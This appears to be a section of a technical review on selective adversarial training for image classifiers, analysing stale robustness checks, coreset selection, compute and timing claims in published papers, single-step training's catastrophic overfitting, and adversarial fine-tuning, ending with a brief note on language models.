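For a deep network, Λ is still hard to find because it has to hold for every input in the box and for all the weights that training passes through. Multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a valid Λ, but it is usually too large to guarantee the verdict for even one update. A backward pass from one attacked image measures the sensitivity only at that image and the current weights.

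PGD may miss the worst point in the box, so it can overestimate the margin m and make a verdict seem safe for longer than it is. Momentum carries part of each update over into the next, so at a typical setting of 0.9, one update can move the weights by up to ten times ηG. A program could instead measure how far the weights have moved since the check, which also accounts for updates that cancel out.

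The bound suggests that checks should be more frequent when the learning rate is high. With minibatches of 128, an epoch over CIFAR-10 has 391 updates. At a learning rate of 0.1, a point needs a margin of about 39GΛ to be guaranteed to stay robust for a whole epoch, but at 0.01 only 3.9GΛ. If G and Λ stay the same, checking every ten epochs after a tenfold cut in the learning rate gives the same guarantee as checking every epoch before it. A schedule that raises the learning rate again partway through training would need more frequent checks at that point.

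A point judged robust can still become vulnerable when the learning rate is low. Rice and colleagues saw robust overfitting begin only after the first cut in the learning rate. Many small updates in a similar direction can add up to a large change, and the network may also become more sensitive as it fits the hardest images.

### Rechecking one stored variant

Sensei-SA, the selective method of Gao and colleagues, rechecks a skipped image only on its stored variant, so it can't detect a weakness to the image's other variants. For example, the stored variant might be rotated 25 degrees to the right, while the network has started to fail on rotations to the left.

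If the network starts to mislabel 5% of the allowed variants of an image, checking one random variant per epoch would take 20 epochs on average to find a mislabeled one, while checking ten per epoch would take 2.5.

The stored variant was the worst of ten, so it may be more likely than the others to have a high loss again. But the network has trained on that exact variant in every epoch since, which tends to keep its loss low even if the loss rises elsewhere in the neighbourhood. The longer the program skips an image, the less a passed recheck is likely to show about the other variants.

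After a failed recheck, the program waits until the next epoch to search for new variants, which adds a further delay. If an image becomes vulnerable just after its recheck in epoch 10, the program detects this in epoch 11 at the earliest and searches for new variants in epoch 12. Searching immediately after the failed recheck would remove one epoch of this delay. The search's ten forward passes would then run in that epoch instead of the next.

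The strict loss threshold partly makes up for these weaknesses. A loss below 0.001 on a variant guarantees a logit margin of at least 6.9. A threshold of 0.1 guarantees a margin of only 2.3, and the classification criterion accepts any margin above zero. By the bound above, a verdict based on the 0.001 threshold holds for about three times as many updates as one based on 0.1, at least for the variants tested.

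### From every minibatch to never

Selective methods renew their decisions at very different intervals.

| When the program renews a decision | Method | Age of the decision when used | Work per image for each renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each time the image comes up | BulletTrain, margin-based and augmentation-guided selection | no updates | at most two forward passes |
| Every epoch | Sensei-SA | about one epoch | one forward pass |
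| Every few epochs | Fujitsu's patent application | up to the chosen number of epochs | ten forward passes |
| Every 5 to 20 epochs | Coreset selection | up to 20 epochs | usually a full attack |
| Never | Subset adversarial training | up to the whole run | none |

BulletTrain uses each score immediately, so the network isn't updated between the check and the decision. Hua and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods that sped up ordinary training by choosing examples with high losses. To avoid running every example through the network, those methods stored each example's loss from the last time they used it. A stored loss may be stale if the example was last used long ago.

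Frequent rescoring corrects outdated judgments only if the score reflects changes in vulnerability. In the linear example, the margin at the unchanged point rises as the point becomes vulnerable, so a program that ranked points by this margin would rate the point as safer even if it rescored the point after every update.

Subset adversarial training, the method of Losch and colleagues, attacks the same images throughout training. Leaving an image unattacked doesn't mean it was judged robust, so there is no such judgment to become outdated, but the method also doesn't detect when an unattacked image loses its robustness. Attacking a fixed half of CIFAR-10 still came close to full adversarial training, so a large and varied attacked set seems to protect most of the other images without any rechecks.

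### Training on a coreset for many epochs

*ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2021) uses a longer interval. Its method trains on a coreset, a small weighted subset that stands in for the whole training set. It attacks every image in the coreset each time it trains on that image, and leaves the other images out of training until it next selects a coreset.

The program chooses the coreset S and its weights γ so that the gradient of the training loss on the coreset is close to the gradient on all the images. With g_i for the gradient on the attacked version of image i, the error to minimize is

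$$\Gamma=\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\,g_j\Big\|$$

Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so the program uses one of two approximate methods. CRAIG minimizes an upper bound on the error and gives each chosen image a weight equal to the number of images it represents. GradMatch reduces the error directly, adding one item at a time and recalculating the weights. To save time, both use only the gradient for the network's last layer and choose batches of 20 images instead of single images.

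For example, suppose four images have the gradients (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), which add up to (4, 2). The first and third images, each with a weight of 2, give the same total, so the error is zero. After several epochs of training on those two images alone, the four gradients might be (0.5, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0.2) and (0, 1). The true total is now (1.5, 2.2), but the coreset gives (1, 0.4). The error is now 1.87, while the length of the true total is 2.66.

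An unselected image was therefore redundant for the model's old weights, but not necessarily robust. Still, the decision to leave it out can become outdated in the same way, because the program renews the attacks on the chosen images at every use, but not the choice of images or the weight given to each.

In their 2022 paper, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a bound that includes this error. For a convex loss with a Lipschitz constant σ, weights that stay within a distance Δ of the best weights θ*, and T steps of gradient descent at a suitable learning rate,

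$$\min_{t<T}L(\theta_t)-L(\theta^*)\;\le\;\frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sqrt T}+\frac{\Delta}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Gamma_t$$

The first term shrinks as training goes on, but the second is proportional to the average error over all the steps. Selection makes the error small only at the step where it happens, and nothing in the method keeps it small until the next selection. The bound also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so it supports minimizing Γ but doesn't guarantee a result.

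The following results are for GradMatch; CRAIG's were similar. Each pair of figures gives full training first and coreset training second.

| Training method and data | Coreset share | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 85.41% / 83.07% | 44.19% / 41.52% | 344 / 179 |
| PGD in the ℓ∞ norm, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 83.14% / 80.67% | 41.39% / 45.23% | 293 / 148 |
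| PGD in the Euclidean norm, SVHN | 30% | 95.32% / 95.57% | 53.02% / 50.41% | 389 / 126 |
| Perceptual attacks, CIFAR-10 | 40% | 86.02% / 83.14% | 48.04% / 46.11% | 1,683 / 787 |
| Perceptual attacks, 12 ImageNet classes | 50% | 91.22% / 87.08% | 53.23% / 53.17% | 5,613 / 2,866 |
| Single-step attack, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 86.20% / 82.53% | 47.54% / 47.88% | 31 / 16 |

Perceptual attacks limit how different an image can look after the change, as measured by another neural network. For those two rows, robust accuracy is an average over attacks not used in training. The first three rows use a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

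Coreset training took about half as long as full training or less in every row, and lost at most 2.7 points of robust accuracy. The 3.8-point gain in the second row probably reflects a weak baseline, since full training with ten-step PGD did worse there than full training with a single-step attack, despite taking more than nine times as long.

Part of the time saved seems to come from skipping epochs. The TRADES run started with 30 epochs on all the images. Full training took 3.44 minutes per epoch, so 30 full epochs and 70 epochs on half the images should have taken about 224 minutes, not counting selection, but the reported time was 179 minutes. In the pseudocode, coreset selection can't begin before epoch 60 with these settings. If the program didn't train from epoch 31 to epoch 59, the expected time is about 174 minutes plus selection, which is close to the reported time. The same calculation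 for PGD in the ℓ∞ norm gives 148 minutes, the time reported. Full training for equally few epochs would also have been faster, so the table probably overstates how much time the coresets themselves saved.

### How often should the program choose a new coreset?

Dolatabadi and colleagues renewed the coreset every 20 epochs in the first three experiments, and every 10, 15 and 5 epochs in the other three. They based the interval on earlier work on ordinary training, which usually used more than 15 epochs. In their own tests, they varied the size of the coreset, the number of initial epochs on all the images, and the selection method. Coresets gave lower robust error than random subsets of the same size, and a longer initial phase generally helped a little. They didn't vary the interval alone, so its effect on robustness is unknown.

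The interval between selections has a large effect on computation. With ten attack steps and a coreset of half the images, training takes an average of 5.5 units per image in the full dataset per epoch, compared with 11 for full adversarial training. Each selection with the same attack adds about 10.5 units per image. The average total per epoch is therefore about 6 units with selection every 20 epochs, 7.6 with selection every five, and 10.75 with selection every other epoch, which removes nearly all the saving. Selection every epoch would take more computation than full adversarial training.

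A weaker attack during selection would allow more frequent renewal, but its gradients might be a poorer guide to the ones that matter in training. The interval between renewals could also change with the learning rate. In the TRADES experiment, the learning rate fell at epochs 75 and 90, but the interval stayed at 20 epochs.

In a separate experiment, Dolatabadi and colleagues added the unselected images back into training without attacking them, which makes the method much closer to the other kinds of selective training. For PGD in the ℓ∞ norm with GradMatch, clean accuracy rose from 80.67% to 84.31%, while robust accuracy fell from 45.23% to 40.05%. They attribute this to the general trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy. Outdated selection could also have contributed, because the network trained on the same unattacked images for many epochs at a time. Comparing several selection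 intervals in this mixed setting could separate the two explanations.

### Counting the points that lose robustness

In ordinary training, a forgetting event occurs when the network misclassifies a training example it previously classified correctly. The equivalent in adversarial training is an example changing from robust to vulnerable under a specific attack. Measuring the risk of outdated robustness judgments would require counting these changes separately for attacked and skipped images.

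Hua and colleagues plot the share of MNIST images in each of their three groups over the epochs. The robust share rises and the outlier share falls, but these are net changes, which can hide much larger movements in both directions. If the robust share of 50,000 images rises from 50% to 51%, 500 images may have become robust while none stopped being robust, or 5,500 may have become robust while 5,000 stopped. Neither Hua and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues report how many individual images changed groups, so their results can't establish how common outdated verdicts were.

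Robust overfitting gives a minimum for how many test images become vulnerable again. In Rice and colleagues' larger network, robust test accuracy fell from 56.8% to 48.6%, so at least 8.2% of the test images lost their robustness, or about one in seven of those that were robust at the peak. The true number could be higher, because other images may have become robust in the meantime. This was full adversarial training, and the network never trained on the test images, so the rate for skipped training images could be quite different.

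Measuring the rate directly wouldn't take much computation. A program could attack the same random 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with ten steps of PGD after every epoch and record which ones changed. This would take about 10,500 units per epoch, or 6% of what selective training takes when it attacks a quarter of the images. The program would have to keep these test attacks out of training, since training on them would change the rate.

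### Preventing and repairing outdated verdicts

The simplest precaution is a stricter threshold, so that a point judged robust can lose more of its margin before it becomes vulnerable. Sensei-SA's loss criterion and BulletTrain's safety factor both have this effect. A stricter threshold helps less when the measurement can improve while robustness gets worse. In the linear example, the point would have passed a threshold of 1 on its unattacked margin both before and after it became vulnerable.

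Random audits would address that problem by attacking a few skipped images in full. If a program attacks a quarter of the images with ten steps and audits 2% of the rest in each epoch, the audit covers 750 CIFAR-10 images and adds 0.15 units to the usual 3.5 per image. If 10% of the skipped images are vulnerable, the audit will usually estimate that share to within about two percentage points. The program could then tighten its threshold whenever the share rose. Audits would also correct BulletTrain's inflated estimate of how many images are robust. But each skipped image would wait 50 epochs on average for an audit, so audits are much better at revealing a general problem than at finding every vulnerable image.

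A small attack on every skipped image does more, because the network also trains on the result, which can keep the margin around a robust point from disappearing. This training seems to matter even when the judgments of which points are robust are accurate and current. In Hua and colleagues' MNIST experiment, a ten-step attack on the current network identified the robust examples, and leaving them unattacked still led to a 1.4-point drop. Those examples probably needed some adversarial training to stay robust.

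The same remedy has the best experimental support on CIFAR-10, where using two attack steps on the robust examples raised BulletTrain's robust accuracy with TRADES by more than four points. Hua and colleagues say that using anywhere from zero to five steps doesn't significantly reduce robust accuracy, but a gain that large is hard to dismiss. The gain doesn't come only from correcting outdated judgments, because the two steps also help with images that BulletTrain wrongly judged robust from the start.

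Another option is to attack every image in the last few epochs. Only the final weights matter to the user, so an outdated judgment that an image is robust does no harm midway through training if the network recovers by the end. In a run of 100 epochs that attacks a quarter of the images, switching to full adversarial training for the last ten raises the average computation from 3.5 to 4.25 units per image. The saving compared with full adversarial training throughout falls from 68% to 61%.

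Dolatabadi and colleagues do the reverse, training on all the images first and on the coreset at the end. Sitawarin and colleagues stop attacks early at first but run them in full by the end, and their results are more encouraging for a full final phase. But their method attacks every image throughout, so the network has less lost robustness to regain. After a long period of skipping, ten epochs at a low learning rate may be too few to restore robustness, while a longer phase would use up more of the computation saved by skipping and could cause robust overfitting.

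## How much time does selection save, and compared with what?

A selective method first has to reduce the number of passes through the network, and the reduction then has to show up in running time. The first part is simple to calculate. For each image, the training program spends c units of computation on the check, K units on the attack if it selects the image, and one unit on the weight update. With a selection share of ρ, the average cost per image is

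$$C=c+\rho K+1$$

Full adversarial training takes K + 1 units. Suppose K = 10, ρ = 0.25 and the check needs one forward pass. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the check takes about a third of a unit. The total is 3.83 units instead of 11, which makes training at most 2.9 times as fast. If the two passes took equally long, the check would take half a unit and training would be at most 2.75 times as fast.

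The time saved depends heavily on the length of the attack and on how many images need it. The table assumes that checking an image takes one forward pass.

| Attack steps (K) | Selection share (ρ) | Selective training (units) | Full training (units) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 6.33 | 21 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 25% | 3.83 | 11 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 50% | 6.33 | 11 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 80% | 9.33 | 11 | 1.2 |
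| 3 | 25% | 2.08 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 25% | 1.58 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 80% | 2.13 | 2 | 0.9 |

Longer attacks bring the speed-up closer to 1/ρ, which is 4 for a share of 25%, but it never gets there. If few images are robust, as with the faces on which Sensei-SA saved no time, a method that skips only robust images has little to skip. In the last row, selection makes training slower. In general, selection saves computation only when

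$$c<(1-\rho)K$$

Selection also saves less time when the attack is efficient. The attack needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights, so each step could take only two thirds of a unit. Full training would then take 7.67 units and selective training 3, making selective training 2.6 times as fast.

A check that runs the whole attack requires at least K + 1 passes, whatever share of the points is selected, which is why informed data selection saved only 2% of the time. Mendonça and colleagues also timed an earlier method that ranks images by how stably a network learns them and then removes half. It took 39,971 seconds, compared with 20,200 for training on all the images, because it must first train a network to produce the ranking.

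### From passes to minutes

On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues measured 198.53 minutes for selective training and 255.62 minutes for full adversarial training, a saving of 22%, or a speed-up of 1.29 times. They describe the speed-up as nearly twofold, but a twofold speed-up would have cut the time to 128 minutes. Elsewhere in the paper, they give three different figures for the reduction in attack computation: about half, a factor of three, and a factor of 1/ρ, which would be four.

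The loss includes both the attacked and unchanged versions of each selected image, so a quarter of the images go through the weight update twice. This raises the total to 4.08 units and lowers the expected speed-up to a factor of 2.7. Full training took 255.62 minutes for 11 units, so selective training should have taken about 95 minutes if time were proportional to the number of units, but it took more than twice that.

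Training time can be nearly proportional to the number of passes when every pass covers a full minibatch. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed three kinds of adversarial training that take 1, 2 and 8 units per image. On one graphics processor, an epoch over CIFAR-10 took 13.08, 25.36 and 104.94 seconds, a ratio of 1 to 1.94 to 8.02.

Selection breaks this pattern because it makes the attacked groups smaller. A graphics processor handles many images in parallel, and a small group may leave much of it idle. The ten attack steps also have to run one after another, however few images the group contains.

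For example, suppose a forward and backward pass over b images takes 64 + b time units, where one unit is the time a fully occupied processor needs per image. A pass over a minibatch of 128 then takes 192 units, so full adversarial training takes 11 × 192 = 2,112. Selective training that attacks 25% of the images takes 64 units for the check, 10 × (64 + 32) = 960 for the attack and 192 for the update, a total of 1,216. Selection avoids 75% of the attacks but saves only 42% of the time, and the speed-up falls from 2.9 to 1.7.

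In this example, the program could restore the full speed-up of 2.9 by collecting 32 selected images from each of four minibatches and attacking all 128 together. But it would then have to train on some of the attacked images after the weights had changed, so those attacks would be slightly out of date. Larger minibatches avoid this problem, but they change how the network learns and use more memory.

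Large networks keep the processor busier than small ones, even with few images. This may be why BulletTrain's measured speed-up on WideResNet-34-10 was 2.2 times, close to the calculated 2.3. Methods that stop each attack separately keep the processor less busy, because they have fewer images left to attack with every step.

Selection doesn't reduce peak memory much either. The weight update still needs the whole minibatch, and Ye and colleagues' loss also needs the attacked quarter if the program computes both parts together. Their gradient-matching rule can use far more memory. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so storing a separate gradient for each of 128 images at 32-bit precision takes nearly 6 gigabytes. Calculating the gradients in smaller groups saves memory but again leaves the processor less busy.

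### Running times that don't fit together

Asante and colleagues report much larger savings on two of their three datasets. When it attacked 20% of each minibatch, augmentation-guided training took 14% less time than full adversarial training on CIFAR-10, 56% less on CIFAR-100 and 50% less on Tiny-ImageNet-200. The table gives the times in minutes.

| Training | Share attacked | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet-200 |
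|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 3.25 | 8.07 | 64.68 |
| Full adversarial training | 100% | 18.73 | 36.63 | 230.21 |
| Informed data selection | 100%, then 20% of the pool kept | 24.18 | 23.97 | 247.51 |
| Margin-based selection | 20% | 99.94 | 100.09 | 403.07 |
| Augmentation-guided | 20% | 16.13 | 15.95 | 114.03 |
| Augmentation-guided | 30% | 16.33 | 16.56 | 121.51 |

Training should take almost the same time on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both have the same number of training images, all the same size, and the experiments used the same network for both. CIFAR-100 needs 100 outputs instead of 10, but that adds only about 46,000 weights to roughly 11 million. Each selective method did take about as long on one dataset as on the other, but full adversarial training took twice as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, and ordinary training took 2.5 times as long.

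The saving on CIFAR-100 is therefore large only because the baseline was slower. Compared with the 18.73 minutes that full training took on CIFAR-10, it would be 15%, almost the same as the saving on CIFAR-10.

Informed data selection attacks every image, so it should take about as long as full adversarial training. It took 29% longer on CIFAR-10 and 8% longer on Tiny-ImageNet-200, but 35% less time on CIFAR-100. This suggests that the CIFAR-100 baseline of 36.63 minutes is too high.

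A different calculation points to CIFAR-10 instead. Ordinary training takes 1 unit per image and full training takes 11, so the difference between their times is the time for 10 units, and the remainder is fixed overhead. Augmentation-guided training with a share of 20% takes about 3.67 units, including two forward passes for the check. At these rates, it should take 7.4 minutes on CIFAR-10, 15.7 on CIFAR-100 and 109 on Tiny-ImageNet-200. The measured time is more than double the prediction on CIFAR-10 but close to it on the other two datasets.

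Idle hardware could explain the excess on CIFAR-10, in which case the close match on CIFAR-100 is a coincidence. Raising the selection share from 20% to 30% means attacking 50% more images, which adds one unit per image. By the figures above, this should have added 1.5 minutes on CIFAR-10, but it added only 0.2. Attacking a small group of CIFAR images apparently takes nearly as long as attacking a somewhat larger group. On Tiny-ImageNet-200, where the images have four times as many pixels at their original size, the increase was 7.5 minutes, compared with an expected 16.6. Larger images keep the processor busier, so a saving of about half is plausible there.

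A saving of around 15% therefore seems a better estimate for both CIFAR datasets than the reported 56%. Chance variation probably doesn't explain the slow baselines on CIFAR-100, since repeated runs differed by only about 0.02 minutes. A longer training schedule, different numerical precision or another program running on the same machine could each have doubled the time. Asante and colleagues name the graphics processor but don't report the number of epochs, minibatch size or precision, or link to any code, so the cause is unclear.

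The times for margin-based selection are even harder to explain. On CIFAR-10, it took more than five times as long as full adversarial training, although it attacks a fifth as many images and its check needs only one forward pass. Augmentation-guided training needs two passes and an altered copy of every image, yet it finished in a sixth of the time. The rule itself can't require 100 minutes. The program probably processed images inefficiently, perhaps one at a time, so the comparison reflects the two implementations more than the methods.

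The timing table also leaves out random selection, which would have been the most informative comparison. Random selection attacks the same number of images without any check, so subtracting its time from that of augmentation-guided training would show how many minutes the check takes.

### Attacking every image with a single step

A method that saves 15% or even 50% also has to compete with simpler ways of saving time. One is to attack every image with a single step, which takes only 2 units per image.

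Wong and colleagues found that single-step training works if the attack starts from a random point in the box and takes a step slightly larger than the budget. Researchers had long dismissed single-step training because the resulting networks failed against PGD. Wong and colleagues tested PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a 50-step PGD attack and ten restarts. All the runs in the table used a cyclic learning rate, which rises from zero and falls back, and mixed-precision arithmetic, which does part of the calculation with numbers stored in fewer bits.

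| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the unchanged image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

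Seven-step PGD still gave the most robust network, by 4.6 points, but single-step training reached 45% robust accuracy sooner. It took 6.34 minutes (15 epochs), while PGD took 17.49 minutes (10 epochs). Selection could at best about match the single-step time. Attacking a quarter of the images with seven steps takes 3.08 units instead of 8, so PGD's 10 epochs would take 6.7 minutes if selection lost no robustness and left no hardware idle.

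On MNIST, Wong and colleagues also used formal verification to prove that, with a budget of 0.1, 96.8% of test images were robust after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. This is better evidence than results from PGD attacks, although it covers only small networks and an easy dataset.

The same experiments show how much a speed-up depends on the baseline. Wong and colleagues estimate that 205 epochs of the original 2017 recipe by Mądry and colleagues would take 4,966 minutes on their own machine. Their PGD runs still attacked every image with seven steps, but reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.49 minutes, about 280 times as fast. Part of the difference comes from a smaller network, and much of the rest from the new schedule and arithmetic. A selective method can therefore look extremely fast compared with the original recipe even if selection contributes little.

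### The sudden collapse of single-step training

The two runs in the table with zero robust accuracy suffered what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against multi-step attacks drops to zero within a few epochs, even on the training images, while accuracy against the single-step attack rises rapidly. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts this with robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually. In its experiments, a network that overfit catastrophically also lost almost all the features it had learned to share between classes.

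A single step can miss a weakness that lies partway to the edge of the box. Suppose the loss rises until the pixel values have changed by 4 levels, then falls back to a low value by 8. One step of 8 levels from the unchanged image lands where the loss is low, so training has nothing to correct. A network trained with single steps can therefore lower its training loss by giving the loss surface this shape, without becoming robust. PGD with steps of 2 levels reaches the peak at 4.

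This fits the pattern in the table. A step of 8/255 from the unchanged image, or 16/255 from any random start, moves almost every pixel value to the edge of its allowed range. A step of 8/255 or 10/255 from a random start leaves many values inside that range, and training on these points makes a weakness there less likely to go undetected.

The training loss doesn't reveal the collapse, so Wong and colleagues check for it by attacking a minibatch of training images with PGD, and they stop training when accuracy drops. This only partly rescued the two failed runs. Because training ended so early, they reached robust accuracies of 38.86% and 40.38%, with clean accuracy of about 71%. Random starts don't prevent every collapse, since the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs also matter.

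Later work has produced many remedies. *SORA* (2026) divides them into three main types: adding randomness to the attack, adding a penalty for distorted behaviour to the loss, and adapting the attack's step size. There are now enough of these methods to need a common test, which *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) aims to provide.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before a collapse, a few attacked training images have a lower loss than they had before the attack, although the attack is supposed to raise it. The thesis adds a penalty on such images and reports that this prevents the collapse and improves robustness with almost no extra computation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that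 triggers a particular response from a network. Its two remedies, fine-tuning the network and limiting weights that are far larger than the rest, come from backdoor research.

These remedies don't work against every kind of attack. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. With a limit of 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, training with a 20-step attack gave 36.2% robust accuracy, and training with a single step gave 0.0%. The network trained with a single step labelled 90.4% of images correctly after the single-step attack, compared with 77.5% of unchanged images, so it had learned to use the attack's changes to identify the correct label.

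Scaling the single-step changes down towards zero didn't reveal the weakness. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the attack changed the wrong pixels, whereas in the usual pixel-box setting the main problem is the size of the change. Random starts and adaptive step sizes therefore don't fix the weakness. The team proposes softer labels and a loss that balances clean and robust accuracy, which narrow the gap with multi-step training. Selection can save more time where a reliable attack needs 20 steps, because the speed-up given by the formula is then up to 3.3.

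### Adding robustness in the last few epochs

Training can also save time by starting with ordinary examples and running attacks only at the end. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (*A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, 2020) started with a network trained on ordinary images and trained it for ten more epochs with PGD attacks on every image. They kept the learning rate low at first so that the network wouldn't lose what it had already learned, then raised it for a few epochs and lowered it quickly. They had found that keeping the learning rate constant for longer stretches led to more overfitting on the attacked training images.

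The table gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, and training time. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 2/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Full adversarial training | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.25% / 45.84% / 5,418 minutes | 88.15% / 51.7% / 486 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | 62% / 20.50% / about 5,000 minutes | 68.15% / 23.29% / 486 minutes |
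| ImageNet | 68.0% / 45.0% / about 280 hours | 69.5% / 43.0% / 32 hours |

Jeddi and colleagues report that their method cuts training time by a factor of eight to ten. But their figure of 486 minutes appears to cover only the fine-tuning. Ordinary training of the same network on CIFAR-100 took about 750 minutes, which brings the total to about 1,240 minutes and the speed-up closer to four. The larger speed-up applies when a trained network is already available, as is common with ImageNet. Pretraining on more data also helped. A CIFAR-10 network pretrained with 500,000 additional images reached 52.8% robust accuracy after fine-tuning.

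The gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 is less impressive than it looks, because the baseline was weak. The baseline used a slightly different network, and its accuracy matches the 2017 results of Mądry and colleagues. Rice and colleagues' larger network later reached 56.8% with full adversarial training, though under a ten-step attack. Without AutoAttack results for the fine-tuned networks, it is also unclear how much of their robustness would hold against a stronger attack.

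Fine-tuning may have little advantage over efficient full training unless a suitable network already exists. Wong and colleagues trained a PGD network in 68.8 minutes, a seventh of the fine-tuning time, although the machines and networks differed. Its robust accuracy was 50.69% against a harder attack, only a point below that of the fine-tuned network.

An experiment by Gao and colleagues seems to contradict the fine-tuning results. They trained networks normally, generated rotated and shifted variants of each training image, added the variant with the highest loss to the training set, and retrained for five epochs. For a fair comparison, they generated as many variants as Sensei does over a whole run, which would be 1,000 per image over 100 epochs.

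| Dataset | Retraining | Sensei |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 78.26% | 88.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 68.24% | 79.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.72% | 70.70% |
| IMDB | 70.21% | 81.75% |
| SVHN | 68.30% | 80.20% |

Retraining gave much lower robust accuracy on all five datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it was 14 points worse than training on one random variant per epoch. This is probably because the variants stayed fixed. They were hard for the original network, but after an epoch or two of retraining, the network may have learned them and become weak on others. Jeddi and colleagues instead generate new attacks as the weights change. Adding robustness late can therefore work, but preparing the attacks in advance is a poor way to do it. Retraining also saved little computation here, because its search for variants was as large as Sensei's.

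### What selection can add to these methods

A better learning-rate schedule and mixed-precision arithmetic combine easily with selection, because they change the number of epochs and the time per pass but not which images to attack. But short schedules leave fewer chances to correct a bad choice. If a program attacks a random quarter of each minibatch for ten epochs, it never attacks about 6% of the images.

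Combining selection with single-step training gains little. The attack takes only one unit per image, so attacking 25% of the images speeds up training by a factor of at most 1.3, and attacking images in smaller groups could easily cancel that out. The combination could also be unstable. Losch and colleagues saw robust accuracy fall to 0% when they attacked only the hardest tenth of the images, even with several attack steps.

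Selection saves no time in "free" adversarial training, a 2019 method, because the attack takes no extra passes that could be skipped. Each backward pass provides the gradients for both the image and the weights, and the program repeats each minibatch several times so that the attack can build up. On ImageNet, free training took 52 hours to reach the robust accuracy that single-step training reached in 12.

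A more promising combination is to attack every image with one large step and give the remaining steps only to selected images. If a quarter of the images get nine more steps, the total is 1 + 2.25 + 1 = 4.25 units, which makes training 2.6 times as fast as full training. The first step can also serve as the check, because it shows which labels flip immediately. BulletTrain's better runs come close to this design, since they use two steps on images that seem robust.

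With fine-tuning, the time saved depends on whether pretraining is counted. Ordinary training for 200 epochs takes 200 units per image, and fine-tuning for ten epochs with ten-step attacks takes another 110. Attacking only 25% of the images cuts fine-tuning to 38 units, which lowers the total by 23%. For someone who already has the pretrained network, training is 2.9 times faster. But an ordinarily trained network has almost no robust accuracy, so a method that skips only robust images would have to attack nearly all of them in the first epochs. Attacking a fixed share avoids this by leaving many vulnerable images unattacked, and ten epochs may not be enough to reach them all.

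### Language models

All of these running times come from image classifiers. The cost formula would also apply to language models, with K as the computation needed to attack one training example. Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change it in small steps as PGD changes pixel values, and searching for a harmful wording can take far more than ten passes. If an attack took 100 units, attacking a quarter of the examples would make training up to 3.8 times as fast. The check would be harder to adapt, because a language model produces a sequence of tokens instead of one label, and a margin between two classes has no direct equivalent for a whole answer. We also can't tell from results on images whether robustness to attacks on some prompts would extend to prompts that weren't attacked during training.
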